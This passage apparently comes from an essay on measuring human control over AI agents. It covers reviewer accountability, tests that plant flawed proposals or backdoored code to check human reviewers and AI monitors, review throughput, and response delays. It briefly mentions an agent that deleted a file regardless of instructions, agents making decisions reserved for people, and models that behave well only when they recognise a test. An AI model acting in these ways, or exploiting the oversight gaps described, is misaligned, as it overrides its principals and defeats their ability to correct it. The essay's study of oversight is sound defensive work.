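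Liability depends on a fuller kind of responsibility than any of these numbers measures. The person who approved everything unread may have neglected a duty, or may have had two seconds for each decision and no way to understand it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against putting people in a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability, without real control over the result. Douer and Meyer describe a similar case, in which an operator has a duty but lacks the authority or means to fulfil it. Their score can help reveal such cases, but a score of 0 does not excuse someone who had time to read and chose not to. A court also has to ask what the person should have known. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* accounts for this by including the knowledge expected of each agent in its measure of blame.

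Ability is the best of the four to track when watching for a loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have it, people must be able to change their goals, find out what is happening, decide what to do and intervene effectively, with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Anyone or anything they rely on must also pursue sufficiently similar goals.

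This definition allows for a lot of delegation. A manager who no longer chooses each step of a project may still be able to change its aim or cancel it. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. Whoever designs an indicator therefore has to state whose ability it measures and over which decisions. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or shutting down an agent, and report any case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway.

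### Can anyone test an unused ability?

A critic could object that ability is much harder to observe than credit or past interventions. Nobody can wait for a disaster to find out whether a person would have stopped it. And the formal power to press a button gives little influence to someone who doesn't understand what the agent is doing.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a test that covers much of this. The company plants flawed proposals among the real ones and counts how many the human decision-makers override. It can also plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already tests screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the inspectors know in advance.

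The careful reader who had never needed to intervene would pass such a test, while the person who approves everything unread and the person who had gone home would fail. The test therefore distinguishes between people who can have the same logs, credit shares and scores under Douer and Meyer's formula.

It also addresses the objection about understanding, because a reviewer who doesn't understand a proposal is unlikely to spot its flaw. Heitzig and Potham address the same objection by calculating V(g) from how a person with limited information and reasoning would act. If a person can always press "stop" but would recognise only one harmful action in five, the probability of preventing harm is 0.2, not 1.

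People can also lack understanding when no one has taken power away from them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with AI assistants. In some, the assistant writes a complete script for a personal decision involving the user's values, and the user appears to follow it word for word. These users could have written something else, but that alone would not rule out disempowerment as the study defines it, because it counts people as disempowered to the extent that, among other things, their beliefs about reality are inaccurate.

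A test of ability should also measure how quickly people act, because a reviewer who always reaches the right decision may still be too slow to prevent damage. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to end the run.

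The number of reviews alone is a poor substitute for such tests. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. That could be enough if the automated filters reliably selected the most serious cases. Planting flaws would test whether they do. In an emergency, there could be too few reviewers. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 urgent flags would take almost two years to clear, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could probably work faster in a crisis.

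Companies have tested their AI monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind them. Such tests would have limits. If reviewers caught all of 20 planted flaws, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Reviewers who suspect a test may also pay more attention than usual, which would make them look better than they are. A single test also soon goes out of date, because skills may fade when nobody uses them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to invest less in skills that AI seems likely to replace.

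Planted flaws also work only when testers know what a flaw looks like. Pistillo and colleagues worry that once agents set research priorities, people may no longer see which goals the agents are pursuing or why. A company could still test whether its instructions matter by changing the goal in a random sample of tasks, withdrawing the request in others, and measuring how often the outcome changes accordingly. The same comparison exposed the agent that deleted the file regardless. But AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and an agent that follows instructions only during tests would make people's control look greater than it is.
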